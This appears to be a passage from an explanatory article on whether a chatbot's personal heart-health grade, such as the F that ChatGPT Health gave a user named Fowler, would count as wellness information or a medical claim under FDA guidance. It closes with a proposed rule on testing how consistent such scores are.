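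On 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised its guidance on general wellness products, which are low-risk products it does not intend to regulate as devices. Such a product may encourage healthy habits, or link them to a lower risk of a chronic disease if the link is well established. The revision extended the guidance to more wearables that estimate values such as blood pressure or heart-rate variability, as long as their makers intend them for wellness and not for diagnosing or managing a disease.

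That month, Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the agency's job was to "get out of the way as a regulator" to promote AI innovation. According to Fowler, Makary would not accept AI that makes "medical or clinical claims" without FDA review.

A heart grade is hard to place on either side of that line. The table shows how the rules could plausibly apply to five invented answers about the same man. The FDA has not ruled on these examples.

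| Answer | Probable status |
|---|---|
| "Your resting heart rate averaged 58 last year and 62 this year." | Information |
| "Your fitness looks below average for your age. Regular brisk walks may help." | General wellness |
| "Your heart health is an F." | Unclear |
| "You have a 12% chance of a heart attack in the next ten years." | Close to a medical claim |
| "Your data show that you have heart failure." | Diagnosis |

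The best argument for treating the F as wellness is that it names no disease and recommends no treatment. The American Heart Association also scores heart health, and someone can use that score just to decide to walk more. OpenAI also doesn't advertise a heart grade. Fowler asked for one, and that difference matters a good deal under a rule based on the maker's intention.

On the other side, when ChatGPT gave Fowler a D, it had measurements that doctors use to estimate disease risk, and he had also asked about longevity. Few people will read an F for their heart as a comment on their lifestyle, and Fowler took his to his doctor. A disclaimer is evidence of what a company intends, but the FDA can also consider how the company promotes and designs the product. If OpenAI added a button marked "Grade my heart" and said the grade predicted heart attacks, it would have a much weaker case for arguing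 that the answer is information.

The F probably counts as information currently, because neither company claims to offer such a grade. That result is uncomfortable, because the grade would affect the reader in the same way whether or not a company had advertised it.

### Lighter or stricter rules

Supporters of lighter regulation point to the care that people actually get. Alexander told reporters that the average US doctor's appointment lasts less than 15 minutes and that many patients have to make sense of scattered information alone. Hundreds of millions of people already look for health information online, so the alternative to an imperfect chatbot may be a search engine rather than a cardiologist. In the British trial, chatbots and search engines did about equally well. That result is disappointing, but it also gives little support to the idea that banning chatbots would protect people.

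Review could also take longer than the time between new models. Models that OpenAI promoted in July were no longer the default in October. If each new model needed clearance, patients might spend months with a worse one. A broad rule against personal health answers could also remove the charts and record searches that Fowler, Gleason and Blake found useful.

The case for stricter rules is strongest for scores like Fowler's, because users can check a chart or summary against their records but can check an F only against a doctor's opinion. Companies also have little commercial reason to publish how often a grade changes. OpenAI has faced this question since January and has released the product without answering it. Frequent updates make review awkward, but they are also a reason to test, since a model can improve on average while becoming less consistent.

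A narrower rule would meet many of the objections from both sides. Before offering any overall score for heart health, a company would have to state what the score measures, publish how often the same data get the same score, and compare the scores with an accepted risk estimate or, eventually, with which users fall ill. The company could repeat the consistency test on every new model within a day. Charts, summaries and lists of questions for a doctor would not need this evidence, so a chatbot without it could still tell a user that his resting heart rate had risen since the day he bought a new watch.
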